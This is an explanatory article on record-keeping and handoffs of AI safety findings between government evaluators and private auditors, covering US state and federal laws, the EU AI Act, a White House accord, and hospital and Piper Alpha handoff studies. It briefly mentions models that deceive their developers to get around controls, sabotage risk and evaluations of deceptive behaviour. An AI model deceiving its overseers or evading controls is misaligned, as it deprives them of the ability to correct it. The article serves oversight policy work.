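# Record-keeping for AI safety findings passed from government evaluators to third-party auditors

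## Who tests AI systems, who audits them, and what passes between them

Record-keeping for AI safety findings is the practice of writing down the problems found in an AI system, who learned of them, and what they did in response. Two kinds of organisation do most of the outside checking. Government evaluators are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or for weak safeguards. Third-party auditors are private organisations, independent of the developer, that check its systems and practices against a law, a standard or the developer's own commitments. A government evaluator may test a model for a few weeks before release. If an auditor assesses a year later whether the company keeps its safety commitments, it will want to know what the evaluator found.

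A finding is a recorded conclusion that something fails, or may fail, a safety requirement, together with the evidence for it. A handoff transfers a finding, and responsibility for following it up, from one organisation to another. An evaluator that emails a report to an auditor has completed a handoff only if the auditor also takes on the job of checking the repair. A compliance history is the full record, over time, of what evaluators and auditors found about a developer or a model and what anyone did about it. When handoffs fail, this record is incomplete, and the missing entries can't be distinguished on paper from an absence of problems.

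### Evaluation, audit and certification

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for a new auditing profession, gives the most careful definitions. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Researchers usually give the system a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For example, the US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026.

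In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. There have been few audits in AI so far. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, and its job was to judge whether the report's safety argument held.

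A certifier is a private body whose approval has legal or commercial effect. In the European Union, for example, a company cannot sell a pacemaker until a notified body has certified it. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to do this.

These differences affect what a record has to contain. An evaluator might record that a safeguard failed against a certain kind of prompt, on one version of a model under particular settings. The auditor has to determine whether the developer had promised that the safeguard would hold. The measurement alone can't establish that, so somebody has to connect it to what the developer promised.

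### The public bodies

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests models from the leading developers, often before release. Unlike the institute, the EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a potential tester. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

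The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre tests AI systems by agreement with their developers. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, later renegotiated them, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

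CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026). It has no permanent director. The government hired one in April and dismissed him within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

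Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, though they cannot yet point to a finding that anyone changed. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

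The centre has stopped publishing test results, which an auditor would need, but it still publishes advice on how to test. In October it issued joint guidance on incidents during AI training and testing, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

### The private side

METR and Apollo Research are the best-known private evaluators. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk reports, while Apollo focuses on deceptive behaviour. More specialised evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology.

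All of them depend on the developers for access. NPR found that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

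The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: confirming the developer's own results, testing its safety claims by different methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. It expressly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance. In the view of Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and produced one-off assessments of systems that developers kept changing.

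The paper proposes a profession of auditors with deep access to company staff and to non-public material, including model internals and governance records. Each audit report would state one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much the auditor took on trust. At the lowest level, which includes the METR review, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

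Demand for outside assessments of AI developers is rising. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, but statutes are beginning to address audits too. EU notified bodies already have legal standing, but their role under the AI Act covers certain high-risk uses of AI and products that contain it, and they do not certify the general-purpose models that government evaluators test.

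### Should the state or private firms do the work?

Brundage and colleagues argue that private organisations should audit AI systems, with governments overseeing the audits. They oppose leaving audits to governments mainly because AI systems change quickly and take rare skills to examine, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people with those skills. They also argue that governments will already regulate AI and use it for national security, so auditing it as well would give one institution a great deal of power over the technology. Under their proposal, the state would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent ones, roughly as it does in financial auditing.

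The paper openly describes how that model has failed. Auditors who drew most of their revenue from a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed years in which the regulator deferred too much to the manufacturer. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect to carry out the audits.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, argues that public bodies should run the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI. It compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks to outsiders were large and uncertain, where checking a company's claims was costly, and where the auditor had to handle sensitive information. The most safety-critical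 AI tests have all of these features, especially those that look inside the model. Under its proposal, private firms, overseen by public bodies, would do the governance and security audits and the "black-box" tests, in which the tester only sends prompts and reads the answers.

The authors acknowledge that this evidence has limits. The study describes who audits what in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. Heavy state involvement in dangerous industries may reflect good design, public alarm after accidents, or both.

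Despite their contrasting titles, both papers propose a private profession overseen by the state, and they disagree mainly about who gets deep access to the model. Recent events partly support each side. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US might need hundreds of staff. A budget of $10 million would pay for fifty people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The American centre's case therefore supports the doubts about government capacity. SecureBio's four days support the other side, because a private evaluator that works at the developer's invitation has little power to insist on more time.

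A third proposal aims to make private auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse, paid for partly by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so that no company could pick its own. The paper predicts that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence of federal agencies, so it proposes that government oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work itself.

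Under all of these plans, one organisation will hold findings that another needs, so this dispute matters less for record-keeping than one might expect.

### Three routes for a finding

Suppose a government evaluator finds that a model's safeguard against questions about biological weapons fails when a user spreads the request over several messages. Nine months later, a private auditor starts checking whether the developer has kept its safety commitments. The finding can reach the auditor in three ways.

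The evaluator can send the finding directly to the auditor. This route avoids the developer, which has the most to lose, but it has three requirements. The evaluator must know who the auditor is, and developers' reports on their own models sometimes leave outside assessors unnamed. The evaluator must also be permitted to share the finding, which rests on access that the developer granted. The terms of that access may restrict whom the evaluator can tell, even when the testing isn't classified. Finally, the auditor must have a duty to act on the finding.

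The finding can also reach the auditor through the developer. Government evaluators already report to developers, and according to Brundage and colleagues, developers have fixed problems that the UK and US bodies found in tests before release. But unless a later auditor has an independent way to learn what the evaluator found, they will learn of such a problem only if the developer kept the evaluator's report and hands over all of it. The paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't help when the auditor doesn't suspect that a report exists.

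The last route is publication, in a report or a shared database. Anyone can use it, and no one has to know in advance who the auditor will be. But it depends on the evaluator continuing to publish, which can end suddenly, as it did at the American centre. A public report may also have to omit the prompts that broke the safeguard, since they would help an attacker, and an auditor cannot repeat the test without them. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm after the event, not test findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. They do not include government findings in its contents, though the tracker would be a suitable place for them.

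No formal channel from a government evaluator directly to a private auditor appears in the Associated Press account of the American centre, in Brundage and colleagues' summary of practice as of December 2025, or in the centre's own statement of its functions, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The October guidance covers information going to the government, not from it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises it as saying that developers should have outside auditors assess their controls, and should voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the National Security Agency. A developer could follow this guidance in full without any information passing between the government and the auditor.

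This does not prove that no channel exists. These documents deal mainly with the United States and leave the question open for the UK institute and the EU AI Office. Most testing contracts are also confidential, so an evaluator could have agreed to brief a developer's auditor without outsiders knowing. NIST lists voluntary agreements with both developers and private evaluators among the American centre's tasks, and a clause about sharing findings could presumably go into both kinds of agreement.

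## What current laws require to be handed over

A finding can reach an auditor by three routes, and American laws and bills rely on the one through the developer. They specify what developers and auditors must send to the government, often with exact deadlines, and leave auditors to get everything else from the company they are auditing. The European Union's AI Act requires a public authority that finds a fault to inform a private certifier, but only for the AI systems that certifiers approve, not for general-purpose models.

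### Illinois: the first mandatory audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the possibility that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

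From the same date, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks and public reports. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. A different section requires developers to report incidents to the state, so an auditor could complete the required audit without checking whether the developer had reported every incident. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, which gives the auditor a reason to ask for its incident records.

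The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who conducted the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The auditor does not have to give each deviation a number or a deadline, report whether the developer fixed the previous year's deviations, or state which documents the developer withheld.

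The report goes to the developer, not to the state. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full text. But the Act exempts full reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to receive some.

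The auditor is entitled to see more than the state is. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. These include the previous year's audit report, so from the second year an auditor can demand its full text. But the developer may make the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, so an auditor could read a government evaluator's report without being able to keep a copy.

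### What the Illinois auditor can learn of public findings

The Act does not list incident reports or government findings among the things an auditor must receive. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but auditors are not on that list. The reports are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agency will report on incidents every year from 2029, but only with anonymised, aggregated data that an auditor couldn't match to a company. In practice, the auditor has to get incident reports from the developer.

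Most government test results would not count as incidents, because the Act's definition generally requires death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The test that defeated the biological-weapons safeguard in the earlier example, for instance, hurt nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if the deception occurs in a test meant to elicit it.

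The auditor is therefore entitled to the government evaluator's finding only if it is "reasonably necessary" to the audit. There is a good argument that it is, because the framework has to cover how the developer reduces risks and how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, and a failed test by a public body is relevant to both. A developer could reply that the government ran its test under a separate agreement, outside the framework. Nobody has settled this question, since the first audits are more than a year away.

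An auditor may at least get a hint that such a finding exists. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing it. But the Act doesn't define "third-party evaluators", and a developer might not count a government body as one.

The penalties give the auditor only modest help in obtaining documents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act penalizes failing to have an audit performed but does not list withholding a document from the auditor, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the Act requires. A careful auditor would ask in writing for all government test reports and incident reports, then record the request and the answer in the part of its report on the information it reviewed.

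### California and New York: incident reports without audits

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois used the same template as California and New York and added an audit requirement. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish frameworks, report on new models, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Neither state requires an audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also notes.

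California's omission follows from the thinking behind its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Incident reports go to the state because it is supposed to do the verifying. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

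By January 2028, California officials may hold two years of incident reports on the companies that Illinois auditors are examining. The Illinois Act gives those auditors no right to obtain the reports from California, though they can ask the developer for its copies.

Auditors would benefit from asking for every version of an incident report. A developer that reports an incident to New York after three days and to California after fifteen may describe it differently, because it will have learned more in between. Illinois allows, but does not require, a developer to amend its first report when it discovers new information. An auditor who sees only one of these documents could mistake an early guess for the final account.

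### The Great American AI Act and its successor

*The Great American AI Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, proposes a more elaborate federal system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. The draft would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the federal testing centre, then called CAISI. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to retain an IVO for audits at least twice a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the revenue threshold.

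Unlike the Illinois auditor, an IVO would send its report to the government itself. The report would identify any failure or material weakness in compliance and recommend corrections. It would also describe any material limit on the IVO's access, so a reader would know if the developer had refused to show it something. The draft then sets out a series of follow-up steps:

1. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer sends the centre a report on the main findings and its planned response, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
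2. Within another 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has actually done.
3. If the IVO later determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because the model has changed, it has seven days to send the centre a supplemental report.
4. The developer has a further seven days to respond to the centre, again with the IVO's opinion.

The centre would pass very little information back to the IVO. It would test models, receive incident reports and license the auditors, so it might well hold a test result that contradicted an IVO's conclusion. But the provisions on the IVO's access, reports and follow-up do not require the centre to share that result. The centre would publish summaries of audit findings, but only in aggregate form. It could also order an extra audit, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding or to monitor a significant change in risk.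 Such an order would at least alert the IVO to a possible problem, which a sensible official would explain.

A confidentiality clause might make sharing harder. It would bar the centre from publishing information that a company had given it for purposes such as model testing unless the company consented, and would bar any government from using the information to regulate the activity it concerned. Showing a result to one auditor in confidence is not publication, but an IVO's report could lead to enforcement, so a developer could object that the government was indirectly using voluntary test data to regulate it. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence stating whether the centre may brief an IVO.

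According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft's sponsors split it into separate bills, and the safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July.

That bill would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to assess, at least every six months, whether their safety measures were adequate. A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The IVO would send each report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The Under Secretary could also see the unredacted report and the supporting material. If the IVO found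 an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill's sections on reporting and verification do not require the Under Secretary to send an IVO incident reports or test results. The bill would limit access to incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", and it does not say whether an auditor's staff could qualify. The IVO would, however, have more power over the developer than an Illinois auditor has. It would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents, and a developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day. An IVO could probably force the developer to produce a government finding, but only if it already knew the finding existed.

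*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Illinois audits might never start, depending on which version of the bill passes, if either does. The July version would override state laws on AI audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The rewritten version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict.

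### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. Developers of high-risk systems usually check their own compliance. Outside assessors called notified bodies mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

Where a notified body is involved, the Act contains a duty with no equivalent in the American texts. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, investigates AI systems that may pose a risk. If it finds that a system breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct or withdraw it, and it must inform the relevant notified body. Information then passes from a public body to a private one, as it would from a government evaluator to an auditor. The Article gives the company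 at most 15 working days to make the correction, but it sets no deadline for informing the notified body and doesn't require the authority to send its evidence.

The developer has a parallel duty under Article 20. If it learns that its system poses a risk, it must immediately investigate and inform both the authority and the notified body that certified the system, describing the fault and any correction. The notified body should therefore hear of some faults from both the authority and the developer. If only the authority reports a fault, the notified body has reason to ask what else the developer has withheld. An Illinois auditor cannot make this comparison because it has no second source.

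Under Article 45, notified bodies must also tell the authority that designated them which certificates they have issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn. They must tell other notified bodies about the refusals, suspensions and withdrawals, and share negative results with those that assess the same types of system. This makes it harder for a company that fails with one notified body to start again with another.

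The handover requirements for incidents are weaker. Developers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and widespread harm. The authority does not have to forward the report to the notified body, although the developer must cooperate with that body in the investigation where relevant.

Providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could share earlier findings with those experts, since they would be working on its behalf, but the Act does not require it to share them with an auditor hired by the developer. An auditor checking a developer's safety framework in Europe would therefore depend on the developer's files, as in Illinois.

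Information from the AI Office can reach a certifier indirectly. Under Article 75, a market surveillance authority can ask the Office about the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system when it lacks the information needed to finish investigating that system. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the authority then finds that the system breaks the rules, it must inform the certifier (the notified body). This route is available only if the model is part of a certified product and the authority has already opened an investigation. Even then, the certifier may learn only that the product failed, not what the Office found in the model.

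The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For high-risk systems, the Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on a high-risk duty should check its start date in the current consolidated text.

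### The White House accord

The developers' September 2026 pledge to use outside auditors is part of a broader accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The auditor reports its findings to that committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains.

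The White House published deadlines in early December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before some of the standards they might be expected to audit against are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

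The accord does not specify what an auditor must test, so much will depend on the auditor's contract with the developer. These contracts are therefore the quickest way to close the gap. A developer could agree to hand over every report it has received from a government evaluator, along with its incident reports, and could allow the evaluator and the auditor to speak directly. Some of the firms likely to do the reviews had already met the American testing centre by the time of the signing, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though this does not mean they exchanged any findings.

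### Who must send what to whom

In this table, "auditor" includes notified bodies and IVOs. "Empty" means the regime creates no duty to send a record in that direction. For the two federal proposals, "empty" refers only to the provisions on audits and reporting.

| Regime | Public body to auditor | Auditor to public body | Developer to auditor | Developer to public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | **Empty** | **Empty** | All material "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report within 30 days |
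| California SB 53 | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | Incidents within 15 days; risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | Incidents within 72 hours; risk assessments |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | **Empty**, apart from orders for extra audits | Report after each audit; supplemental reports within 7 days | Unredacted records; account of corrections made | Incidents within 15 days; response to the audit within 30 days |
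| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | **Empty**, apart from orders for extra assessments | Report at least every 6 months; imminent risks within 72 hours | Unredacted records; planned corrections within 14 days | Incidents within 72 hours; response to the assessment within 30 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems with a notified body | Notice that a system breaks the rules | Certificates issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn | Notice of risks and corrections | Serious incidents within 15 days or sooner |
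| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | **Empty** | **Empty**, apart from experts the AI Office appoints | **Empty** | Serious incidents without undue delay |
| White House accord (voluntary) | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty**; left to the contract | **Empty** |

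## What is lost when findings are passed on by word of mouth

An auditor may hear about a finding in a phone call or meeting even when no law requires the government evaluator to send it. Speech is enough when the listener can act at once and nobody will need the details later. For example, an evaluator can phone to say that a report is on its way, or that a safeguard has just failed and the developer should switch a feature off today. A finding that someone has to check next year needs a written record, because listeners forget most of the details within minutes and can only pass on what they remember. The safest practice is to write the finding down, talk it through, and have the receiver repeat it so that the sender can correct mistakes (a "read-back").

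Nobody appears to have measured how much information is lost when evaluators pass AI safety findings to auditors by word of mouth. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses hand over patients at every change of shift. Nearly all of it concerns colleagues in the same institution rather than communication between a public body and a private one.

### Twelve fictional patients

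Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, invented 12 patients, each described by 20 facts. Five doctors then handed the patients over in a chain. They used speech alone for four patients, speech with note-taking for another four, and speech with a printed sheet of the facts for the last four, so each method was tested on 80 facts.

| Method | Facts kept after one handoff | Facts kept after five |
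|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 26 of 80 (33%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Speech with notes | about 92% | 85.5% |
| Speech with a printed sheet | 100% | 99% |

Using speech alone, the doctors lost 54 of the 80 facts at the first handoff, more than at any later one. At each later handoff, they lost on average almost half of what was left. The first handoff is also the most relevant to AI. A finding that reaches an auditor through the developer has gone through at least two handoffs, and probably more, since the employee who took the evaluator's call may not be the one who briefs the auditor.

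The doctors lost important facts as often as minor ones. This undermines the usual defence of informal briefings, that anything serious will get through. Taking notes prevented most of the loss, but by the end of the chain the notes still lacked about three of each patient's 20 facts. If a safety finding lost the version of the model that failed in the same way, an auditor couldn't repeat the test.

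The experiment used only five doctors, too few to establish a reliable rate of loss, and they had to memorise long lists of facts about fictional patients. Doctors on a ward already know some of their patients and can look at the chart, but they are also interrupted, while the five doctors worked in a quiet room. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real conversation, though the gap between 2.5% and 99% is too wide to be explained by the choice of doctors.

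### What doctors leave out on real wards

Losses observed in hospitals are smaller but still large. *Morning Handover of On-Call Issues* (Devlin, Kozij and colleagues, 2014) studied what trainee doctors at two Toronto teaching hospitals told the day team after a night on call. Over 26 days, the researchers used patients' records to identify 141 clinically important issues that had come up overnight. The trainees failed to mention 40.4% of them in the morning and wrote nothing in the record about 85.8%. These figures imply that the trainees neither mentioned nor wrote down at least 37 of the issues, about a quarter. The researchers presumably found these because other staff had left traces in the records.

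Teams omitted the fewest issues in meetings where they discussed every patient in turn from a written list. Devlin and colleagues put the odds of an issue being mentioned at about four times higher with this method. Sunnybrook Research Institute's *Always Connect*, an account by one of the hospitals, reports that teams used it 63% of the time. Otherwise, the trainee had a single chance to raise issues or told one senior colleague. An evaluator and an auditor could easily copy the list method by discussing every finding in order, including those they both believe the developer has fixed.

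Written notes also leave out information. Researchers at an American teaching hospital recorded 503 of these handoffs, known there as "sign-outs", and collected many of the accompanying notes. The doctors spent a median of 35 seconds on each patient. They described the patient's current condition in only half of the spoken sign-outs and 38% of the written ones. Some patients had two sign-outs in one evening, and 22% of the second ones left out or distorted important information from the first. The listeners rarely noticed unless the patient was harmed.

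One of these patients was an alcoholic with a racing heart. The departing doctor told the next one to feel free to treat the patient for alcohol withdrawal if the anxiety began to look like withdrawal, but did not ask the colleague to check. The written note left out the patient's drinking history. The patient went untreated for several hours and deteriorated badly overnight. A separate analysis of the sign-outs, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, linked omissions to possible delays in diagnosis and treatment, and to near misses.

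Doctors are especially likely to leave out warnings about what could go wrong next. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, asked doctors to hand over a set of clinical cases and found no such warning in 54% of the spoken sign-outs. For one case, only 16% of the doctors gave a warning. An AI evaluator might similarly report that a safeguard held but not think to add that it would probably fail if the developer changed the filter in front of it, even though a year later the auditor may need that warning more than the result.

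### Forms, checklists and the I-PASS trial

One remedy for the omissions in both speech and notes is a standard form. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* (Ferran, Metcalfe and O'Doherty, 2008) compared a week of handoffs on plain paper at a Cardiff hospital with a week on a standard form. The share of essential information recorded rose from 73% to 93%, and the share of patients whose injured side was not recorded fell from 42% to about 2%. But doctors recorded relevant blood results only about a fifth of the time with either method, and Ferran and colleagues suspected this was because the form had no field for them. Designers of a form for AI findings may likewise cause evaluators to omit information, without noticing, by not including a field for it.

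Checklists for spoken handoffs have had more modest results. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* (Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues, 2021) reports on 120 observed handoffs between operating-room staff in two Iranian hospitals. With a checklist on the wall, omissions fell from about 18% to 12% among staff who assist the surgeon directly, and from about 17% to 14% among those who work around the operating table. The handoffs also took longer. Staff who were trained but did not use the checklist did not improve significantly.

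People can benefit from a checklist without following it strictly. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* (Bietke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examined 107 handoffs from ambulance crews to a German children's emergency department, and is one of the few studies in which information passed from one service to another. After the hospital introduced a standard order for the conversation, crews passed on 22% more key information without taking significantly longer, and doctors remembered 16% more of it 15 minutes later. Only about half of the handoffs followed the protocol, and these were no better than the rest. The researchers concluded that the quality of the conversation mattered more than following the protocol.

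The strongest evidence that better handoffs prevent harm comes from I-PASS, a program for doctors in training. Its name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the receiver restates what they heard, a form of read-back. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of I-PASS on children's wards in nine hospitals. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

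The trial compared each hospital with itself before and after the program, so something else that changed in the meantime might explain the fall in errors. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed level, though, which makes a general improvement in the wards a less likely explanation. Error rates did not change significantly at three of the nine hospitals, and the researchers could not identify why. They introduced the read-back together with workshops, written templates, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the separate effect of the read-back is unknown.

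In a later study of 32 hospitals, harm related to handoffs fell by about 47% after they adopted I-PASS, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Amazing Results from I-PASS Implementation* (2022). Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handoffs were still better 18 months later, but readmissions had not changed significantly. The evidence that structured handoffs convey more information is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make patients safer.

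### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen traced the first explosion to a pump that the night shift restarted without knowing part of its pipework was missing. The information had to pass only from one crew to the next, and no public body was involved.

During the day, a maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from the pipework of pump A and covered the opening with a metal plate. The crew could not refit the valve before the end of the shift, so they suspended the job until morning. The platform controlled such work with written permits, and the valve had its own. A supervisor returned this permit to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which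 condenses the inquiry's report.

At the change of shift, the crews discussed the maintenance planned for pump A under a second permit. Nobody mentioned the valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log referred to it. About three and a half hours after the crew suspended the valve job, pump B failed, and the platform needed pump A to keep producing. The operators knew about the pump's permit, and the overhaul it covered had not started, as the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) explains, so they concluded that the pump was safe to switch on. Gas leaked from the loosely fitted plate, which was hard to see from the pump, and caught fire.

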